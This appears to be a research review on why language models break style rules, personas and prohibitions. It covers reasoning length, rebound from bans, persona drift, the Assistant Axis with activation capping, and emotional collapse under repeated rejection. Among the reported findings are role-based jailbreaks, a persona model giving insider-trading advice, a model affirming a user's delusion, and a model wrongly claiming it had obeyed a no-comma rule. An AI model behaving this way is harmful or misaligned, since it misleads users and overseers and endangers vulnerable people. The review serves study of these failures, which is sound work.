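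Individual combinations varied far more. The reminder raised o4-mini's compliance by about 25 points in one case and lowered DeepSeek's by 30 in another, but each combination had only ten prompts, so a 30-point change is three responses. A closing reminder probably helps a little and is easy enough to be worth adding, but these results don't justify relying on it.

In the same experiment, adding arithmetic problems lowered compliance more when there were more style rules, at least for some models. When the number of problems rose from zero to three, o4-mini's compliance fell from 100% to 97.1% with one rule and from 55.0% to 32.5% with five. With five rules, Llama's compliance fell from 95.0% to 75.0%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65.0%.

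Rules can also make a model worse at the task. In Mittal's tests with a single arithmetic problem, adding a rule lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek, and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. Mittal also reports a larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. Without a test of three problems and no rule, we can't tell how much of that fall the rule caused. Oddly, o4-mini scored 53.7% with five problems, twice its score with three. The scoring may partly explain this, because the program took the last number in a response as the answer.

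### When the persona is the competing demand

A persona can be one of the demands that make a model break a style rule. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, along with a substantial task. They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable rules to both.

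The role lowered compliance in all eight models tested, by 17 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4 followed every rule in 78.4% of cases without a role and 58.3% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 74.9% to 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 89.4% to 60.1%. Compliance across the eight models ranged from 75% to 89% without a role and from 52% to 60% with one, so being good at following rules without a role did little to prevent the drop.

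One user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a thirteenth monthly salary in German text, in a prompt that banned commas from the response. With no assigned role, the model wrote only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a closing note, and used four commas. In the note, the model said that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. It had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the text around it.

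The longer responses that personas produce explain very little of the fall in compliance. In about 33,000 checks of individual rules, Ji and colleagues found that a persona multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.124, or by 0.127 after they adjusted for the length of the first response. If a model follows a rule 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 0.124 gives about 1.1 to 1, or 53%. In the toy calculation, the persona subtracts about 2.1 from the log-odds.

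The kind of content the model adds therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Compliance fell most for rules about wording, such as required and forbidden words, and held up better for rules about layout, such as titles. In Mittal's experiment, by contrast, bans on words were among the safest rules. A role brings its own vocabulary and ways of explaining things, which can conflict with a ban, whereas an arithmetic problem gives a model no particular reason to use a banned word.

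An AI judge, whose scores on this point agreed well with those of human raters, also found more expert content in most models' responses when they had a role, though not in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Dropping the persona to protect the style rules would therefore reduce the expert content in most models' responses.

These personas were mostly occupations and came in the user's message. A developer who puts a character and a list of style rules in the same system prompt creates a similar competition, but the outcome could differ if the model gives system prompts more weight than user messages. Ji and colleagues also didn't test whether adding style rules weakens a persona.

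### Rules for the reasoning text

Developers sometimes want to control a model's reasoning text, for example so that users can read it in their own language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning with one of six types of rule. The rules told the model to reason in a certain language, stay under a word limit, finish with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals or avoid commas. Six open models answered each question twice, once with the rule applied to the reasoning text and once with it applied to an explanation in the visible response.

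On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of visible responses but only 15.6% of reasoning texts. Qwen3-235B did best at both, with 78.7% and 25.0%. No model ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. The word limit slightly inflates these scores, because Kwon and colleagues set it at a length that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts would meet without any instruction.

Language was the exception. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, so models can apply some rules to their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training explains the general weakness. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer and puts little weight on the form of the text before it, so a model gets little practice at following instructions there.

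More training improves compliance but lowers accuracy. Kwon and colleagues edited samples of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning so that they obeyed the rules, then trained the model on them. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Training for longer raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Pointing out the failure and asking again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Some of that gain came from second attempts that were short enough to meet the word limit.

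These results make it harder to test whether a pirate persona survives answer thrashing, because the outbursts over the triangle problem occurred in reasoning text. A model that thrashed in its default voice may never have used the pirate's voice in its reasoning. A fair test would check the voice of the reasoning before the conflict begins, or look for the breakdown in the visible reply.

### Rules for the answer that follows

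Long reasoning can also affect whether the answer follows a rule. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test that adds one, two or three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, which range from primary-school exercises to AIME, a difficult American competition. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of its responses.

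Its compliance was 71.1% on the school problems and 20.0% on AIME. Qwen3-32B showed a similar fall, from 73.3% to 18.3%. But OlympicCoder-32B's compliance was 36.7% on the school problems and 38.3% on AIME, and a few of the weakest models complied equally poorly on both.

Unfinished responses may account for some of the fall. Fu and colleagues stopped each response at 16,384 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that point would not have written an answer to which it could apply the rule. This is most likely to happen on competition problems, which require the longest reasoning.

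Reasoning can weaken compliance even when the task isn't difficult. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary writing prompts with checkable rules and asked them to think step by step before answering. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Mixtral, the one exception, improved by about three points.

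Li and colleagues read through the responses and found that reasoning helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter exactly six times. It tended to hurt when the model focused on planning the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that the rule did not allow. In one typical failure, the model added a comment to a response that should have contained only a quotation. This is much like the analyst's commas, because in both cases the model broke a rule by being more thorough than the prompt asked.

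They also looked inside the models for a cause. When a model writes a token, it assigns an attention weight to each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. Earlier tokens with higher weights have more influence on that step. Li and colleagues measured the average weight on the words that state the rule:

A = (1/n) Σ aⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens in the rule, aⱼ is the weight on one of them, and the sum runs over all n. They compared A while the model wrote its answer with and without reasoning first. A was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the model break a rule than when reasoning had helped. They show this comparison for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and give further examples from others.

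Attention on the rule almost inevitably drops as the model reasons. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly, so each token has a weight of 0.01. After 400 tokens of reasoning, the same attention is spread over 500 tokens, and each has a weight of 0.002. The fact that attention drops more when the model fails to follow the rule is therefore better evidence than the drop itself. Even that is only a correlation, and the natural next step would be to raise the attention on the rule artificially and see whether failures become less common.

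### Uncertainty, length or distance

Harder problems tend to make a model less sure of its answer. They also tend to make it write more, which puts the answer further from the rule. Any of these could explain why compliance falls, and the remedies differ. Developers could watch for uncertainty and intervene if that is the cause, or repeat the rule near the end if the cause is distance.

The evidence on uncertainty is indirect. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models on reasoning problems, keeping each problem the same but changing how the prompt presented it. They scored the models' answers, and the prompts contained no style rules. Asking the models to also count keywords lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems from 88.3% to 82.2%. Mixing the sentences of several problems together, which added no text, lowered it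 from 89.5% to 55.1%.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether entropy could be used to distinguish more demanding prompts from less demanding ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The average entropy of the generated tokens scored 0.62 for a second task and 0.61 for shuffled sentences, but it was no better than guessing when the prompt contained more irrelevant problems. Prompt length was also no better than guessing for shuffled sentences, since shuffling adds no length. Load can therefore do a lot of damage with little rise in average entropy and no increase in prompt length.

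A score computed from the models' internal activations separated the prompts almost perfectly in all three cases. Load evidently changes a model's activations in ways that barely show in its output probabilities. The comparison slightly favours the activation score over entropy, since Gupta and colleagues trained the score to recognise these kinds of load. Average entropy can also miss a spike at the few tokens that determine whether the model follows a style rule.

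One of Mittal's examples may show such a spike in entropy. Llama had to name the stand that holds a ship's compass, answering only in capital letters. It first answered "BIMINI", then corrected this to "Binnacle", which it wrote with lowercase letters both times. The response had no other lowercase letters, and the model seemed least sure of itself at that word. Mittal attributes the lapse to how people usually capitalise the term, but uncertainty could also explain it. The entropy at that token would help to decide between the two explanations, but Mittal didn't measure it.

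The evidence that longer reasoning weakens rule-following is more direct. Fu and colleagues forced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer rules its answers followed. They used the school problems for this test, so neither harder questions nor the token limit is a likely explanation. Their training experiments are consistent with this result. The same model followed every rule 19.1% of the time when trained with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, compared with 14.3% when the limit was 8,000. The shorter limit also left it much worse at mathematics.

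Other studies found a weaker connection. Li and colleagues report no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance, but their prompts were mostly writing tasks, which may not have produced reasoning long enough for an effect to show. In *ReasonIF*, models broke more rules on question sets they found harder, with an average correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and compliance. After adjusting for length, the correlation hardly changed for three of the six models, but it fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. Each correlation comes from just five question sets, too few to settle whether difficulty matters apart from length.

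To test whether distance from the rule mattered, Fu and colleagues repeated the rule at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, a much larger gain than Mittal's closing reminder produced in the cleaner test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 17.1% to 21.7%. Both models became less accurate, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This reminder may have worked better because of its position. Mittal's came at the end of the prompt, so a reasoning model such as o4-mini still had to write all its reasoning before answering.

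The rule also appeared twice, so this doesn't prove that distance is the cause. To test this, researchers could repeat the rule at the start of the reasoning. If distance matters, that should help much less than a reminder at the end.

The best-supported explanation for why models break rules about the answer is the text that comes between the rule and the answer, although the experiments that manipulated it used only a few models from 2025 or earlier. This can't be the full explanation, because in Ji and colleagues' study a role of a few words greatly reduced compliance, and the length of the response made almost no difference to that reduction. A reminder near the answer may help less in such cases, because a competing instruction is still in force.

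## Instructions not to say something

System prompts often contain prohibitions, such as "never use this word" or "never say you are an AI". These rules put the unwanted words into the model's input, which can make the model more likely to repeat them. Several researchers have compared this to how people struggle to keep a thought out of mind.

### The white bear

In a classic experiment reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to speak their thoughts aloud and ring a bell whenever a white bear came to mind. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

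The students who first tried to suppress the thought of the bear still mentioned it or rang the bell 6.3 times on average, more than once a minute. When they were then asked to think of it, their average rose to 22.1, compared with 16.4 for the students who had started by trying to think of it. Both groups had heard the bear named, so naming it can't by itself explain the difference.

Daniel Wegner later proposed a mechanism, ironic process theory, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). In this theory, a person suppressing a thought runs two processes. An operating process makes an effort to find other things to think about. A monitoring process automatically checks for the forbidden thought, so that the search can resume if it appears, but this checking also makes the person more sensitive to the thought. Normally the operating process has the larger effect. *When the Antidote is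 the Poison* explains that stress, distraction or time pressure can reverse this, because they weaken the effortful search much more than the automatic check. The forbidden thought then comes to mind more often.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested the theory by combining 31 studies to compare people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. Without mental load, such as having to memorise a string of digits, the suppressors had the thought much less (by 1.38 standard deviations). Under load, they had it more (by 0.34). After suppression ended, they had it slightly more (by 0.19), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias from small studies.

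Part of the +0.34 under load may come from the comparison group thinking of the target less, because load also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought. Wang and colleagues left out studies whose comparison group could think about anything, so their figure doesn't show that trying to suppress a thought is worse than not trying.

Suppression does not always backfire. MRC CBU's *suppressing distressing thoughts improves mental health and this can be trained* (2023) summarises a study in which 120 adults practised suppressing fearful or neutral thoughts for three days. Their fears did not increase, and the fears they suppressed became less vivid.

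### Priming and rebound

Telling a language model not to say a word could make the model more likely to say it, for two reasons. Priming means that mentioning the word makes it more likely, whether or not the prompt forbids it. Rebound, in the strict sense used here, means that forbidding the word makes it more likely than mentioning it without forbidding it would. The invented numbers below illustrate why the distinction matters.

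| Prompt | Probability of "sheep" |
|---|---|
| Write about animals on a farm. | 0.1% |
| Write about animals on a farm. The word "sheep" has five letters. | 1.6% |
| Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep. | 0.4% |

Naming the word, as in the second prompt, makes "sheep" sixteen times as likely as it is with the first prompt. The prohibition removes three quarters of that probability, so it works, but not well enough to cancel the priming. "Sheep" is still four times as likely as with the first prompt, so the prohibition seems to have backfired if the second prompt is left out. Rebound would require a figure above 1.6% in the last row. A study needs something like the second prompt to detect rebound, and most studies of this subject don't have one.

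### Testing for rebound with 5,000 prompts

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts, each with a topic and an instruction not to use a certain word, followed by distracting text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and the distracting text is a sentence about cows and pigs. The distracting text was up to 1,024 tokens long and was either related to the topic, grammatical filler, or a restatement of the surrounding text. The researchers measured how likely nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, were to produce the forbidden word as the next token.

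They expressed it as surprisal, which is −log₂ p for a word with probability p. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Their main measure is

Δs(ℓ) = s_base − s(ℓ)

ℓ is the distractor's length rank, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and s(ℓ) is the forbidden word's surprisal after that distractor. The baseline, s_base, is the word's average surprisal after the longest 5% of distractors. If "sheep" has a surprisal of 6 bits just after the instruction and 16 bits after a very long distractor, Δs is 10 bits, and the word is 1,024 times as likely just after the instruction.

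Mann and colleagues count any positive value as ironic rebound, and found large ones in nearly every model. But the baseline uses the same kind of prompt, with the same prohibition, at a greater distance, so a positive value means the word is more likely soon after the prompt mentions it than much later, which priming would also cause. Their second measure compares the prompts with neutral ones that omit the prohibition, and with it any mention of the word, so this measure can't separate rebound from priming either.

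According to the abstract, rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors". The appendix contradicts the claim about length. It lists the point at which the effect fell to half its peak for each model and type of distractor. In 26 of the 27 combinations, that point was between 0.04 and 0.23 on the length scale, so the effect had halved within the shortest quarter of the distractors. The other combination showed no rebound. The regression tables don't support the claim either, because they list differences between models and omit the effect of length. Support for the claim about semantically related text is mixed, since such text produced the largest total effect in five of the nine models.

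These are also probabilities at one position, not words that a model wrote. Some of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so they are unlikely to treat "do not mention sheep" as a rule.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured the change in the forbidden word's score. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. Of more than 1,000 heads, 26.7% raised the word's probability, 29.7% lowered it and the rest had little effect. Only 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The heads that lowered the probability most were around layers 8 to 13 of the model's 32, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. The largest effects were about 4 units of log-odds, enough to multiply the odds of the word by about 55.

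This is good evidence of internal conflict, with some parts of a model promoting a word while others suppress it. It is weaker evidence of rebound, because a head that copies any recently mentioned word would also count as an amplifier. Repeating the test with a prompt that mentions sheep without prohibiting the word would show whether the prohibition affects these heads.

### Looking for the forbidden concept inside the model

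Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to the missing comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They then used linear probes, simple classifiers that score from 0 to 1 how clearly a concept is present in a model's activations.

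At layer 12, the average score was 0.14 when the prompt did not name the concept, 0.83 when it forbade the concept and 0.90 when it asked for it. These scores were taken at the tokens of the concept's name, where a high score is to be expected. A harder test described the forbidden concept instead of naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". With the probes applied to all tokens and the scores averaged over layers, the score was 0.55 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

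Strict rebound predicts that the forbidden concept will score highest, but Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their results don't consistently show this. The forbidden concept did score highest in a few early layers. At layer 3, when the probes read only the last token, a forbidden concept scored 0.67 and a requested one scored 0.37. The wording of the prompts may explain this difference. Their sample prohibition ends with "white bear", while the sample order ends with "in the description", so the last token is much closer to the concept's name in the prohibition.

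The comparison still isn't ideal, because an order to include a bear also gives the model a reason to plan for it, which could raise the score. The study therefore rules out a strong rebound but not a modest one, in which a prohibition would score lower than an order but higher than a neutral mention.

There is only weak evidence that a forbidden concept affects the wording of the finished text. The study reports that models never wrote a forbidden term, but it had first excluded any responses that did, keeping 375 of 408. If the other 33 all broke the rule, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that never raised the subject. The remaining responses were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to those prompts were (0.285 compared with 0.273), which the researchers interpret as leakage. But they were further from it than responses to prompts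 that forbade something unrelated, such as flowers (0.297).

### Which prohibitions fail

Whether a prohibition holds depends heavily on how likely the word was in the first place. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and ran each with and without a ban on that answer. When the word had a probability below 0.2 without the ban, the model wrote it anyway in 5% of samples. When the probability was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. A fitted curve describes the average trend:

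P(violation) = 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

P₀ is the word's probability without the ban. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed and 13% of those where it succeeded, or about one prompt in six overall. Rana calls this priming. The comparison prompt never named the word, so some of the increase could be rebound, but either way it explains only a minority of failures. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 and the model still produced the word. Attention did not distinguish failures from successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

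A one-word answer is close to a worst case for a ban, because the model has few alternatives to "Paris". Bans work better when the model can avoid the word by rephrasing. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of closely related ones, with 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed and banned them. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2% with reasoning off, and reached 97.4% with reasoning on. Naming the words must have primed the models to use them to some extent, but the ban had a much larger effect.

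Older models followed such instructions less reliably. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested prohibitions on whole topics, in conversations designed to lead to the forbidden one. OpenHermes-7B raised the topic in 33% of replies without the prohibition and 36% with it. For GPT-4, the prohibition cut the rate from 33% to 13%. Training OpenHermes-7B on examples of successful avoidance lowered its rate with the prohibition to 17%, measured on topics that weren't in the training examples. Naming a topic in order to forbid it therefore doesn't inevitably make a model raise it.

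### Why load does so little damage

In Mittal's experiment, bans were among the rules least likely to fail under load, whereas ironic process theory, if it applied to models, would predict that they would be among the first to fail. Rana's results fit a simpler account, in which a ban's failure depends less on load than on whether the new material calls for the forbidden word, as a persona's vocabulary can.

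A model has to represent "sheep" in some form to follow a rule about sheep, so the probes would detect the concept even if the rule worked perfectly. ReboundBench also reports that the boost from naming a word fades quickly as more text follows. The prohibition may fade too, since both come from the same few tokens, and the two losses could partly cancel out. No one has measured them separately. That would require comparing a harmless mention with a prohibition, each followed by the same distractors and then a full response from the model.

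### What this means for a system prompt

A rule such as "never use this word" is usually worth including if the word has good substitutes. But banning words can remove the most obvious signs of a style and leave the rest intact, so it may not produce the voice the developer wants. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion chatbot called Lita for a month, with a prompt that gave it the casual manner of a child of about primary-school age and banned poetic expressions. The words named in the prompt became 9 to 15 times rarer per character. But an ellipsis still appeared in 13.0% of responses, although the prompt banned that too, and the intended register did not fully hold.

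Telling the model what to write instead may help. In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues found that the suppressed thought rebounded less when people had a specific distractor to think about. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that wrote out reasoning towards an answer they had already seen. Telling the models not to reveal the answer left their reasoning more anchored to it, while giving them a structure to follow worked better. The paper explains this with ironic process theory, but a structure also gives a model more guidance than a prohibition does. An alternative is not always enough, since the sample prompt in Castricato and colleagues' study already told the model what to discuss instead.

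Developers can also enforce a ban on a word by setting the probability of its tokens to zero. Candussio and colleagues tried this, and people guessed the target word from 38.1% of the descriptions, compared with 23.4% when the ban was only in the prompt. But this method can block too much. When one card banned the phrase "per la miseria", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including the Italian words for "for" and "the".

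"Never say you are an AI" is a harder rule to keep, although none of these studies tested it. When a user asks whether they are talking to a person, the default assistant is very likely to answer that it is an AI, so the forbidden answer starts with a high probability, as "Paris" does. On Rana's curve, a word with a prior probability of 0.05 appears despite the instruction about 6% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 about 39%. Those rates come from one small model giving one-word answers, but the pattern probably applies more widely. The rule also forbids a claim that the model can make without writing "AI", for example by calling itself a language model, so there is no fixed set of tokens to block. The model's maker may also require honesty on this point, and that rule would take precedence.

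## Long conversations, repeated failure and rejection

A rule against admitting to being an AI has to hold even in long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put such a rule in their persona prompts and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds of one user message and one reply. The assigned characters gradually faded towards the default assistant, a change researchers call persona drift. The default assistant can drift too, and in some models it loses its composure entirely when users keep rejecting its answers.

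### How an assigned character fades

The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the television comedy office manager Michael Scott. The models ranged from 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" In the other half, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

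A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fitted the character's background, matched the character's style, and avoided out-of-character remarks, such as mentions of being a language model. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further in the task conversations than in the interviews. In a check of 50 replies, the judge gave the same rating as a human 64% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, which is accurate enough to show a trend in averages.

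Each round asked something different, so a drop in ratings might only mean that the later questions were harder to answer in character. The researchers therefore cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, including the start, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Even with the same questions, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those the same model showed with no persona. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise also got worse, by about the same amount after both kinds of conversation.

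Fading sometimes made a model safer. When the researchers first asked Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, how to hurt someone as badly as possible, it answered in character. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused the same question in an assistant's standard wording. In other products, fading would be a loss. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to teach by asking questions but slips into direct explanations. Even if its explanations were correct, it would no longer be teaching as the developer intended.

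The researchers checked whether the characters were turning into the default assistant or just becoming vague, using software that finds words and word combinations that distinguish one set of texts from another. With no prior conversation, Gemini's answers as Gaston, the vain hunter who pursues Belle, stood out for words such as "Magnificent", while answers without a persona stood out for combinations such as "As", "an" and "AI". As the conversations got longer, the characters' patterns became rarer and the default assistant's became more common. A new search of answers given after a full conversation found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns, so the characters had faded considerably but not disappeared.

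Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, much as long reasoning reduces the attention a model gives to a rule. No conversation exceeded its model's input limit, so the description stayed in the input while the text around it grew. They present dilution as one plausible explanation and did not test it directly.

Length can't be the only cause, because the characters faded more in task conversations than in interviews with the same number of tokens. A few of the task messages invited an answer in the default voice by addressing the model itself ("Who made you?", "What data can you access?"). But most were ordinary requests, and the researchers think that the tasks themselves pulled the models out of character. If so, this is the reverse of the effect Ji and colleagues found, in which a role makes a model worse at following rules. Larger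 models lost less of their character over a conversation, but even Gemini lost a significant amount.

### A direction for the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to measure how close a model is to its default assistant persona. This measure could help show whether other personas fade towards that default.

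They started with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each one, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't take on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role, which is a list of numbers that places the role in the model's internal space. The researchers did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

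v = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

A reply's position on the axis is its projection onto v, which is how far its average activation extends in that direction. A high value means the reply's activations are similar to those of the default assistant.

The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most, without using the default assistant. The first of these directions closely matched the axis. This is evidence that the axis is meaningful, which subtracting one average from another could not show by itself. The default assistant was almost at one end of the first direction, only 3% of the full range from the edge, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. So the biggest difference between characters inside these models is roughly how much each one resembles the assistant.

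Steering along the axis changed behaviour as expected. When a system prompt told Qwen to be an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

### Which conversations move the default assistant

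Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussing whether AI systems are aware of themselves. All three did this whichever model played the user.

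The kinds of message that mattered were fairly specific.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

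The meaning of the latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. They add that the user's message depends on the conversation so far, so the two influences are hard to separate.

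*Persistent Personas?* helps to separate them because it compares answers to the same question after different conversation histories. The answers differed, so the history itself has an effect, at least on an assigned character.

The axis may also explain why those characters weakened faster during tasks than during interviews. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen started far from the assistant end of the axis and gave unethical advice. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen moved back towards that end. When the user then asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. Practical requests seem to pull a model towards the assistant, whether it starts as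 the assistant or as someone else, perhaps because most practical text in a chat model's training is in the assistant's voice.

When the researchers assigned a role and then asked a harmful question, models that started further from the assistant were more likely to answer it, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But moving away from the assistant does not always lead to harm, because the role also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

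In the most worrying cases, no one had assigned the model a role. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that their family was worried. By then Qwen was far from the assistant end, and it told them they were not losing touch with reality.

### Putting a floor under the assistant

Lu and colleagues developed a remedy called activation capping, which sets a minimum value for the model's position on the axis:

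h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, then min(8 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. Capping therefore changes an activation only when it is too far from the assistant end of the axis, whereas ordinary steering changes every activation.

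The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, setting the minimum near the default assistant's average position. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, using ones that assign the model a role likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, since the researchers used the same tests to pick the best of many settings.

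Capping still left many harmful responses. Without it, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction would leave those rates at roughly 26% to 35%.

When the researchers also replayed the conversation about AI sentience with capping and the same user messages, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the user's beliefs. The replay can't show how a real user would have reacted to those calmer replies.

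Capping could be a problem for a developer who wants an unusual persona. A pirate is one of the five roles least similar to Qwen's default assistant, so a minimum that keeps Qwen acting as the assistant would also make a pirate more like the assistant. Qwen was still willing to play the information broker under capping, but the researchers didn't measure how well it kept up harmless characters. They note that replacing "min" with "max" in the formula sets a maximum instead. That might stop a pirate from gradually turning into the assistant, but they didn't try it.

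### When users keep rejecting the answer

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested what happens when the user keeps saying that the model is wrong. One puzzle was to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step. The model was told that a solution existed, but there was none. After each attempt, the user replied with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Other versions used insults, sarcasm or disappointment, and some replaced the puzzle with an ordinary request or an easy question, such as the capital of France.

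The study tested nine models from seven families and collected 4,000 responses from each. A judge model found the most negative sentence in each response and scored it from 0, for no negative emotion, to 10, for a breakdown. A second judge's scores were within one point of the first's on 78% of a sample. Because only the most negative sentence is scored, longer responses have more chances of a high score.

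In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At its worst, it produced broken sentences and rows of crying emoji. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologized extravagantly but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "FORBIDDEN!" in capitals amid otherwise calm working.

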